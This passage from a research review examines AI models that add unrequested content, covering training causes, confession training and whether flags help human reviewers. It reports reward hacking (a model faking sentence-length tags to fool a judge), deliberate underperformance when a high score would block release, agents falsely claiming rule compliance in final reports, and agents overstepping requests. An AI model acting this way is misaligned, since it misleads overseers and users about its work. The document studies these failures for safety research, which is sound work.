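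The last row is a reason to aim the detector where additions are common. Belem and colleagues found that paraphrases of scientific findings changed the level of certainty about 40% of the time, even when the prompt asked the model to preserve it. Not all of those changes would be material, but a detector that concentrated on hedged sentences would raise far fewer useless flags than one that gave all text equal attention.

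The tests described above can hide this problem because about half of their cases contain something to find. GLM-5.3's 76% detection rate and 12% false-positive rate on SilentSwap look respectable, but if they held for single edits, the model would produce about 1.5 true flags and 24 false ones on the proposal, so only 6% of its flags would be right.

A detector can be worth using even if only 15% of its flags are correct. Someone about to sign the proposal could check a dozen flagged edits instead of 200 and, if they judged each flag correctly, would find a given addition nine times out of ten. The same detector would be a poor fit for routine emails, where a missed addition usually does less harm and people may stop reading the flags.

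## Training models to stay within a request and declare additions

Developers could train the model to add less, or to declare what it adds, instead of relying on a detector to find additions afterwards. A model could meet either goal without the other. For example, it could declare everything it adds but still add a great deal.

### Why training may produce additions

Once a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times. A program or another model gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If extra content raises the reward, the model may learn to add it.

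One long-standing explanation is that human raters favour long answers. Developers often ask people to choose between two answers and train a reward model to predict their choices. In such data, the preferred answers are generally longer than the rejected ones, according to *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024). In the multilingual study *PARIKSHA* (2024), people and model judges both slightly favoured the longer answer, and people did so a little more than the models.

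*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that raters may be rewarding useful detail, which makes answers longer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that state-of-the-art reward models can overcorrect for length bias and penalise long answers. A longer answer may also be wordy without adding anything material.

Scoring by checklist rewards additions more directly. Developers use checklists, or rubrics, to score answers to questions that have no single right answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics they analysed rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. Judges who used the medical rubric preferred the trained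 model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they had no rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less concise and less accurate.

Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence for the cause correlational. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested it by changing the reward. Their version splits an answer into sentences and asks a model judge whether each one is correct and contributes enough to the rubric. Several sentences that make the same point have to share the credit for it. Precision is the share of sentences that pass both tests, recall is the weighted share of the rubric covered, and the reward combines the two. With equal weights, it is

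reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose an answer covers 90% of the rubric in ten sentences, but only three of them pass. Its precision is 0.3 and its reward is 0.45. Cutting six of the failing sentences raises precision to 0.75 and the reward to 0.82. Under the usual reward, which counts only coverage, both versions would score 0.9.

Answers from the model trained this way were 2.6 times shorter and covered about as much of the rubric. On one set of medical questions, a judge without a rubric preferred them to the untrained model's answers 68.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for answers from a model trained for coverage alone. This is good experimental evidence that rewarding coverage produces unnecessary content. But the judge used in training relies on the rubric to decide what is necessary, so if the rubric includes a warning the user didn't request, training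 would still reward it.

For coding agents, the usual explanation is that training rewards finishing the task but not restraint. In a common training method, the model makes several attempts at the same task and learns only from differences in their rewards. If eight attempts all pass the tests, they get the same reward, so the model doesn't learn to prefer an attempt that changed one line over one that changed sixty. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) calls a step a "silent fork" when a proportionate action and an excessive one lead to the same outcome. At such steps, models chose the excessive action in up to 91% of the decisions that involved testing, checking or submitting work.

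A missing signal explains why training doesn't remove excess, but not where the excess comes from. Ke, Zhang and colleagues found that edits grew when only correct repairs earned a reward, which is more direct evidence that this kind of training can create excess. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) also attributes agents' continued attempts after they should have stopped to training that rewards completion, but this is an interpretation that the paper did not test.

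Training on long tasks may make the problem worse. Moonshot AI's announcement of Kimi K3 lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations (Kimi, 2026). K3 was also the model that most often edited files in Lim and Neo's questions-only sessions. The company says that because training emphasised long, difficult tasks, K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when it meets a minor problem or an unclear request. This is plausible, because an agent that works alone for a day can't stop at every ambiguity. But Moonshot reports no experiment comparing K3 with a version trained on shorter tasks. It advises giving the model more explicit limits.

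### Teaching a model to make smaller edits

*When Models Edit Too Much* measures how much models over-edit, then describes an attempt to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, out of the habit. The researchers planted one to ten faults in each of 4,141 programs. They tested the trained models on the same types of fault and on 20 types absent from training, such as swapping `any` for `all` or `min` for `max`.

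They compared four methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to reproduce the known smallest repair.
- **Filtered fine-tuning** has the model write eight repairs for each program, then trains it on the three smallest that work.
- **Preference training** also starts from eight attempts, and teaches the model to prefer the smallest working repair to the largest.
- **Reinforcement learning** has the model write 16 repairs and rewards each one by whether it works and how small it is.

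In the last method, a repair that failed the tests scored −0.2. A repair that passed scored

reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance.

An exact repair therefore scores 0.1. Adding 30 unnecessary tokens to a 50-token function, as in the earlier example, gives an excess of 0.37 and a reward of −0.27. This is lower than the score for a repair that doesn't work, so the reward penalizes large edits very heavily.

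The results were as follows, with the last column showing the change on a general coding test:

| Method | Repairs that passed, familiar faults | Repairs that passed, new faults | Excess, new faults | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
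| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Supervised fine-tuning did best on familiar faults but far worse than the other methods on new ones. Its training answers always reversed a planted type of fault, so the model could do well by learning those reversals without learning to repair code without unnecessary changes. Its tiny excess on new faults is misleading because it covers only the repairs that passed. The other three methods trained the model on repairs it had written itself, which may be why they did better on new faults.

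These figures don't include the untrained model, but a second experiment included it. In that experiment, where each program had exactly one fault, reinforcement learning reduced the excess from 0.089 to 0.024, while the share of repairs that passed barely changed, from 74.5% to 75.3%.

The researchers also varied the reward. When they rewarded only correctness, the excess on new faults was 0.189, almost four times the 0.050 they got with the full reward. This supports the view that restraint needs its own reward. Adding a penalty for complex code to the full reward raised the excess from 0.050 to 0.151.

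Most of the improvement didn't require retraining the whole model. With an adapter, a small set of added weights, the model reached an excess of 0.051 and passed 79.7% of the tasks. Zhu, Lim and Kan reasonably conclude that making small edits is more a preference than a new skill, which fits their earlier finding that an instruction to preserve the original reduces over-editing without any training.

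Training on planted bugs in Python also led to smaller edits on real bugs in Java programs. The 4-billion-parameter model's average edit shrank from 51.9 tokens to 35.3. But the model repaired only 7.4% of these bugs before the training and 7.0% after it, so the result is weak evidence about bugs that are harder to fix.

The training also relied on data in which the smallest repair was always correct. Even when the model was rewarded only for making small edits, 77.5% of its repairs passed. In ordinary work, keeping an edit small can conflict with making it correct, as it did for the agent that updated only part of a program to Python 3 and caused later tests to fail.

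The method is harder to apply to prose. For most emails and reports, nobody knows the smallest correct edit, and a reward based on size would barely change if "expect to" became "will". It could even encourage the change, because "We will deliver" is a word shorter than "We expect to deliver". *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns of this kind of side effect, where correcting one bias in a reward shifts the pressure to another. To discourage false promises, a reward would have to measure changes in meaning, which model judges often miss.

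### Training models to confess

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI took a different approach. In the method described in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model first answers the user as usual. A system message then asks for a separate report, the confession, which contains:

1. every explicit and implicit instruction, constraint and aim that the answer should have met;
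2. an assessment of whether the answer met each one;
3. any uncertainties or difficult judgements along the way.

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a task keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, including breaking instructions, inventing facts, exploiting flaws in a test and pursuing hidden aims. On average across these tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

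OpenAI's wording suggests that 4.4% is a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess. The model would then have missed a larger share of its violations, 8.8% if it broke instructions in half of its answers and 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

OpenAI says confession errors are mostly honest confusion, but its announcement doesn't give a rate for false confessions. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four habits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. None of these models had OpenAI's training, so the figures show only that false confessions can be common.

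One experiment tested what happens when the judge is easy to fool. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the letters, but the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

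Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this with an example in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a denial might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge, but the model can instead show exactly how it cheated, which is easy to check. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing honestly has a higher expected reward than denying.

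A newer version of the training made the model more likely to confess that it had failed an objective when it had misbehaved, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. The opposite happened in one test, where the model was told that a score above 50% would stop its release. Some models answer badly on purpose in that situation. After training, the model often admitted that it had given wrong answers but didn't explain why. Similarly, an assistant could admit that it had changed a verb without saying that the change created a promise.

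Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a much simpler training method. They trained models on short conversations in which the assistant answers a factual question, sometimes falsely, and then truthfully says whether it lied. The trained models also admitted to hidden objectives that the researchers had given them in other tasks. On a scale where 1 means perfect detection, questioning the trained models scored 0.98, compared with 0 for the untrained model. A follow-up by Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that, as a side effect, the trained models made more factual mistakes on questions like those in the training.

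Training honest reporting separately from answering might avoid that problem. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an adapter to report honestly and switches it off while the model writes its main answer, so this training can't change the answer.

### From a broken instruction to an unrequested clause

No published study appears to train a model to flag its own additions. Training models to write confessions comes closest, because a confession lists implicit aims as well as explicit ones. Whether that is enough depends on which aims the model lists.

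For the email about the Friday report, a model might list the aims "make the wording neater" and "keep the sender's commitments the same". It would then have to report that adding the free revisions broke the second. If it listed only the first, it could truthfully report full compliance without mentioning them. The confession can miss an addition that breaks none of the listed aims because it starts from the instructions rather than the parts of the answer.

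In OpenAI's own example, the user asked for a letter with sentences of certain lengths, and the model added word counts in brackets. The published paraphrase of the confession correctly reports the broken rule, but it mentions the word counts only as part of the attempt to follow the instruction, not as an addition the user might want removed.

Confessions also work best when the model knows what it did. OpenAI found that almost all the missed violations came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Silent additions probably include many such cases. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer questions honestly and still not reveal what nobody thought to ask about.

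A model may identify a problem when asked about it directly, yet not mention it in the reply the user reads. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) describes a test by Huang and colleagues in which a search had not yet returned its results. GPT-5.5 identified the missing data every time it was asked directly, but mentioned it in 0 of 200 ordinary reports. Telling it to be honest made no difference. The test involved an omission rather than an addition.

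Unprompted reports about broken rules are often poor too. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports of agents that had violated a rule at work. For the six models that broke rules most, the judged sample contained 119 violations:

| What the final report did | Reports |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed compliance | 49 |
| Described the action but didn't call it a violation | 44 |
| Disclosed the violation | 24 |
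| Left it out | 2 |

The 44 reports in the second row show a mistake to avoid when designing flags. A user who reads "I added a clause on revisions" learns that the clause exists, but not that it was outside the request. The other six models disclosed the violation in most of their judged runs, so poor reporting isn't inevitable.

Researchers could use existing methods to test directly whether training makes a model declare its additions. In the planted-fault programs, a computer can list every change a model makes beyond the smallest known repair. Researchers could ask the model to report its unnecessary changes and reward it for matching that list, after allowing for valid alternative repairs. They would then need to test whether the model also reports its additions to contracts and emails, where no such list exists.

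### When does declaring pay?

The effect of any such training depends on what each choice costs the model. Suppose it has already made an addition. Declaring it costs *c*, perhaps because raters mark down an answer that admits to one. Staying silent costs *p* if the judge catches the addition, which happens with probability *q*. On average, silence costs *q* × *p*, so declaring pays only when

*c* < *qp*.

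Training strengthens whichever behaviour scores better on average, even if the model never works out which one that is. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a related problem and derives a threshold for whether a reward will train a model to make claims it can't support. Its experiments used small models on a synthetic task, code and school mathematics.

A judge that misses some kinds of additions more often than others would teach a model to declare some and hide others. Suppose *q* were 44.5% for a stronger quantity ("some" to "all") and 21.0% for a removed hedge ("may" to "will"), the rates at which Chen and colleagues' judges changed their verdicts. With *p* at 10 and *c* at 3, the expected penalty for silence would be 4.45 for the quantity and 2.1 for the hedge, compared with 3 for declaring either. The model would learn to declare the stronger quantity and hide the removed hedge.

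Making declarations free would seem to solve this, but then the model has no reason not to flag everything. It can't always tell what counts as an addition, and a needless flag works like free insurance. To prevent that, the reward also needs a cost for needless flags, *k*. If *s* is the chance that a change really is an addition, flagging costs *sc* + (1 − *s*)*k* on average, and silence costs *sqp*. As long as *c* is less than *qp*, flagging pays when

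*s* > *k* / (*k* + *qp* − *c*).

With *qp* at 3, the costs lead to very different habits:

| Cost of a correct flag (*c*) | Cost of a needless flag (*k*) | What the model learns to flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Any change with the slightest chance of being an addition |
| 0 | 1 | Changes with more than a 25% chance |
| 2 | 1 | Changes with more than a 50% chance |
| 4 | 1 | Nothing |

A separate reward for the report is meant to produce the conditions in the second row. Honest admissions don't reduce the reward for the main answer, so *c* is zero or negative, while the accuracy score should penalise false confessions. This works only if the judge can recognise a false confession. If it accepts every admission as a sign of honesty, *k* falls to zero and the model has a reason to flag even trivial details, such as commas.

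The drawback of this separation is that an addition keeps whatever reward it earned in the main answer. If raters like unrequested revisions, a model can be rewarded for adding them and again for confessing. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. A developer could use the confessions to find additions and penalise them in later training, but confessing would then lead to a penalty again, and the model could learn to stop admitting additions. A safer design would penalise additions using evidence that doesn't come from the confession, such as a comparison with the smallest known repair.

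## Whether flags help human reviewers

A flag protects a user only if it leads to a better decision. The sender of the email about the Friday report might read "I made the date a firm promise" and change it back, or dismiss the notice and send the promise anyway. Researchers have tested several ways of helping people review AI output, but mostly on bugs, wrong answers and faulty video scenes rather than unrequested additions.

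### What counts as help

Suppose a detector flags some of the edits in a long proposal before the author signs it. The flags help if:

- the author catches more of the material additions;
- the author rejects few sound edits because of wrong flags;
- the review takes an acceptable amount of time; and
- the author still pays attention to edits without a flag.

A reviewer has to notice an addition and then decide whether to keep it. A bug should always be removed, but an author who learns that the assistant added an offer of free revisions may be glad to keep it.

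A loss of attention to the unflagged edits can cancel out the benefit of the flags. If the detector flags a share *r* of the additions, the author acts on a share *a* of those flags, and the author finds a share *u* of the unflagged additions, then

share caught = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*u*.

Suppose the author would find 40% of the additions without any help:

| Additions flagged | Correct flags acted on | Unflagged additions found | All additions caught |
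|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| 60% | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| 30% | 90% | 10% | 34% |

In the last row, the author responds properly to nine out of ten correct flags but catches fewer additions than with no flags, because the detector misses most of the additions and the author has largely stopped looking for them.

Wrong flags may outnumber right ones, as in the earlier example where only 15% of the flags on a proposal were right. An author who followed every flag would then undo a lot of good editing.

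Reviewers' speed and confidence are easier to measure than whether flags help them catch unrequested additions, but they are poor substitutes. Reviewers can be fast because they approve everything without reading it. Confidence is useful only if people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, and in experiments that difference is often small.

### Faults that nothing points out

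In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read, run and edit it, and ask the agent about it. They moved on once the code had passed some basic checks and they were satisfied with it. The researchers warned them in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

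For each person, the agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two and failed visibly in two. Code with a silent defect passed the checks, while code that failed visibly did not and came with a comment explaining what was wrong. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the silent defect made it ignore refunds. Running the supplied example might not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

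Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, so a manager would have learned very little from these ratings about whether a defect had been fixed.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the required checks. But in 23 of the 43 failures, all the extra checking was general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In another five, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. A specific flag could plausibly help with both problems by showing people where to look and what the evidence means, but the experiment didn't test such flags.

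Judging participants by speed would also have been misleading, because they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code, so the figures don't prove that slower reading finds more defects.

The visible failures are the closest thing to flags in this study, and participants readily recognised them. But participants had to get the code past the checks before moving on, while the sender of an email can ignore a flag.

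Any effect of a visible failure on later tasks seemed to fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people had a correct task in between, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, a flag on page two of a proposal may do little to help a reviewer catch an unflagged addition on page twenty.

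### A list of requirements and assumptions

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested whether a better account of an agent's work helps people find mistakes. The agent was Magentic-UI, which can browse the web and run code. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary interface, which shows a long record of its steps. They found the record repetitive and missed small errors that changed the result. The second study compared three shorter summaries. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

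The third study built the list into a fuller interface and compared it with the ordinary record. A green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement. The assumptions were choices the agent had made without being told, such as picking the most common breed in a question about dogs. Each person judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. The results were:

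| | Ordinary record | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

A difference of two judgements could easily be chance. The published averages imply that people identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so they caught no more errors with the list. The difference arose because they wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary record and none with the list.

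The higher confidence was misleading. Confidence rose most when people accepted a wrong answer, and it fell slightly, from 5.05 to 4.71, when they accepted a right one.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed. The researchers wrote the lists by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the interface showed a tick. Unlike a flag, a tick signals that people needn't check something. An editing tool that labels a passage "meaning unchanged" could create the same false sense of security, especially if the label comes from a model judge that fails to notice when an edit makes a claim firmer.

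Participants also tended to accept a wrong answer when the agent's process seemed reasonable. A list of sensible requirements can strengthen that impression even if the agent did one of the steps badly. Many people checked what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

The experiment may also have obscured a real benefit. Participants could use a web browser with both interfaces, and several did the task themselves, which would have reduced any difference between the interfaces. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

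### Do reviewers follow wrong flags?

Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied reviewers who had to respond to every flag. Their company, Anoki, generates 15-second video ads for products. Model judges flagged problems such as a garbled label or a suitcase wheel in the wrong place, and five reviewers accepted or rejected each flag. The reviewers could also mark problems the judges had missed.

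The reviewers accepted 75% of the findings about products. On a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing the judge's output, only 26 of the product judge's 56 flags were right, a precision of 0.46. The reviewers therefore seem to have accepted many wrong flags.

The two figures come from different ads, so that conclusion is premature. The judge flagged 70% of the reviewed scenes but only 47% of the labelled ones, so the reviewed ads may have had more faults. On the labelled scenes, it caught 26 of 29 faulty ones and wrongly flagged 30 of 91 sound ones. If its error rates were the same on the reviewed ads, about 65% of those scenes were faulty and about 84% of its flags were right. By accepting 75% of the flags, reviewers would then have accepted slightly too few. But nobody labelled the reviewed ads independently, and the judge may instead have raised more false alarms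 on them.

A comparison on the same ads shows more clearly that flags influence people. Reviewers who saw the flags marked the product as wrong in 58% of the scenes in 60 ads, while two reviewers who saw the ads without flags marked 26% on average. One of those two had marked 57% when reviewing the same ads with flags two weeks earlier, but marked only 19% without them.

The flags could have revealed faults that people would otherwise have missed, or they could have led people to reject sound scenes. Both probably happened, but we can't tell how much each contributed without independent labels for these ads.

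The reviewers rejected 153 of the pronunciation judge's 187 flags. They accepted 90% of the product findings about garbled text but only 61% of those about shape, colour, logos or markings. This may be because anyone can see that a label is gibberish, while checking the shape of a pocket means comparing the scene with a photograph.

Reviewers took a median of 4.1 minutes per ad with flags and 2.9 minutes without. The extra time doesn't explain the extra marks. In reviews without flags that lasted at least 4.1 minutes, reviewers marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for reviewers who saw the same ads with flags.

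Flags may also help a tired reviewer. Without flags, the person who saw the ads both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20. With flags, the same person marked 61%, 50% and 59% for the same ads.

The effect of flags on whether reviewers find unflagged problems is harder to judge. In scenes that more than one reviewer saw, only one reviewer marked the problem in 26 of the 29 cases the judge hadn't flagged, compared with 30 of the 260 cases it had. The flags may have drawn attention away from everything else, or the unflagged problems may have been subtler or not problems at all. To separate these explanations, Agarwaal and colleagues would have had to compare how often people found the same unflagged faults with and without flags elsewhere in the ad.

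### Searching a paper with an audit tool

The largest reported benefit comes from a tool that answers reviewers' questions. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that does computational research and keeps a detailed record of its work. They prepared a paper about one of its projects and planted 36 errors that misrepresented what the code or records showed. Eight reviewers then had an hour each to look for problems.

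Four reviewers had only the paper and the code. The other four also had the research records and an AI audit tool that could search them. Reviewers with the tool found an average of 3.50 planted errors each, while those without it found an average of 0.25, or one error among the four of them.

It is unclear how much of the difference came from the tool. The comparison group had no access to the records and wasn't allowed to use any AI, so an ordinary chatbot or the records alone might have provided some of the same benefit. Each group had only four people, and even those with the tool missed about 90% of the planted errors.

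The tool's effect on false alarms is unknown too, because some of the reports that matched no planted error may describe real faults the paper already had. Reviewers who used the tool reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched a planted error, while reviewers without it reported 21, one of which matched.

How reviewers used the tool may still be a useful model for flags. When one reviewer disputed a supposed statistical error by pointing to a figure in the paper, the tool withdrew its claim. A user could ask a checker why it flagged a sentence, or which sentences promise more than the draft did. To answer, the checker would need the original draft and the request, just as the audit tool needed the research records.

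### Separating changes instead of labelling them

A flagged addition is usually still mixed in with the requested work. An assistant could instead deliver the two separately, much as programmers are often advised to put unrelated changes in separate pull requests.

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested that advice with 28 professional developers and graduate students. The code belonged to a small arcade game. One change gave an enemy a new way of behaving, and the other reorganised a method that all the enemies used. Half of the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received two separate ones. The code contained three planted bugs. The results were:

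| | Changes together | Changes separate |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found by all 14 reviewers | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. Separating the changes may have stopped people from objecting to sound code, but it didn't help them find bugs. But di Biase and colleagues note that in an earlier study by Tao and Kim (2015), students did better on review tasks when changes were separate, in about the same time.

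Labelling and separating probably help in different ways. A label draws attention to a passage, so it could help someone catch an addition they would have read past. Separating the changes gives the reviewer less to understand at once and makes it easy to reject one without undoing the other. If a developer had asked only for the new enemy behaviour, the reorganised method would have been an addition, and a separate pull request would have let them reject it. The experiment didn't test whether reviewers would accept or reject an addition, because participants only judged whether the changes were correct.

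Separating additions could also save developers some repeated work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents. Some described reviewing all the code again after each fix, because the agent might have made unnecessary changes elsewhere. They could safely skip this only if the agent reliably put every such change in the separate part.

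### The closest evidence on flagged additions

None of these experiments compared how many unrequested additions people caught with and without flags. Two of them do include material that resembles additions.

One task given to Magentic-UI was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Only three participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. An estimate in place of a missing price is a material addition, so this is direct evidence that people miss additions. It doesn't show whether a flag would have helped, because the study's interface had no list of assumptions.

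The later studies did list the agent's assumptions, and some participants used them to find errors. In the final study, three of the 12 participants disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them. The accuracy score couldn't reflect this benefit because it compared each answer with a benchmark's, not with what the participant wanted. A list of assumptions might be better at revealing additions than at revealing errors, but someone would have to test that.

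The video ads are the nearest example of flagged additions in text. A model judge compared each claim in an ad's script with the product's listing and quoted any words the listing didn't support. For example, if the task is to advertise a suitcase using its listing, calling it "unbreakable" when the listing doesn't is an addition.

Reviewers accepted 94% of the script findings, but without independent labels, no one can tell how many of these were right. The judge also missed many problems, passing the script in 60 of the 88 reviews in which people marked a script problem. Anoki therefore asks its reviewers about the script of every ad, flagged or not.

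Hiding the flags reduced the marks for problems with the product but not for problems with the script, so flags on text may have a smaller effect than flags on pictures. This evidence is weak, though, because script problems were rare and a model had already corrected some of the scripts. Reviewers also agreed much less about scripts than about products (0.26 versus 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

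The 75% acceptance rate isn't a reliable guide to contracts or emails either. A garbled label is wrong for every customer, and a reviewer can check it against a photograph. But if an assistant changes "We expect to deliver" to "We will deliver", the sentence reads just as well, and the reviewer has to know what the sender asked for to tell whether it is a mistake. People probably still respond to flags in contracts and emails, and probably still need the evidence beside each one to respond sensibly.

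A direct test would give people requests, drafts and edited versions with known additions. Some edited versions would have no flags, and the others would have flags on only some of the additions and on a few sound edits. Participants would need to know what the sender wanted, so that the researchers could distinguish a sensible decision to keep an addition from a failure to notice it.

### Four ways to present an addition

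The designs below differ most in what happens when a busy user doesn't respond:

| Design | If the user doesn't respond | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List at the end | The additions stay in | Users may skim the list |
| Marks in the text | The additions stay in | Users may neglect unmarked passages |
| Additions held back for approval | The additions stay out | Some additions are hard to separate from the rest |
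| Question before acting | The work may have to wait | Too many questions become a burden |

All four work only if the assistant or a checker recognises the addition.

**A list at the end** is easy to produce and works for almost any task, but reviewers can end up reading it instead of the work. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described glancing over an agent's closing summary and concluding from it that the agent had done the right thing. A list would be safer if each item linked to the passage it describes and quoted the old and new wording. Even then, it shouldn't mark the rest of the text as correct, given what happened with the green ticks.

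**Marks in the text** show users the evidence where they need it. Someone who sees "will" highlighted, with "expect to" beside it, can judge the change in seconds. Marks suit long documents because they save users from going back and forth between the text and a list. They require a detector with few false alarms. A tool could make users decide on each mark, as the ad reviewers' software did, but that takes time and is probably worth it only for material additions.

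**Holding additions back** means that they are left out unless the user accepts them. If the sender of the email ignores a separate suggestion about free revisions, the client never sees it, so the sender's silence isn't treated as approval. This design is harder to use when other parts of the work depend on the addition. For example, an agent may have used a reorganised method throughout a new feature, which would break if the method were removed. The code review experiment gives some reason to expect fewer false alarms, but it didn't include an option to decline a change.

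**A question before acting** is the only one of the four that helps when an action can't be undone, unless the agent can hold back the action. Participants who used Magentic-UI liked its clarifying questions and wanted more of them, and two preferred to get several questions in one interruption. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every small decision would overburden users.

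For promises and other commitments, it seems best to leave the addition out and suggest it separately, because a user who overlooks it loses only a suggestion. An agent should ask before it emails a client or deletes a file. Marking additions in the text is a reasonable compromise for a heavily edited document, which would be hard to read if every change were listed separately. A short list is enough for additions that are easy to reverse. None of the experiments compared these four designs, so the recommendations rest mostly on what happens when a user overlooks each kind of notice.
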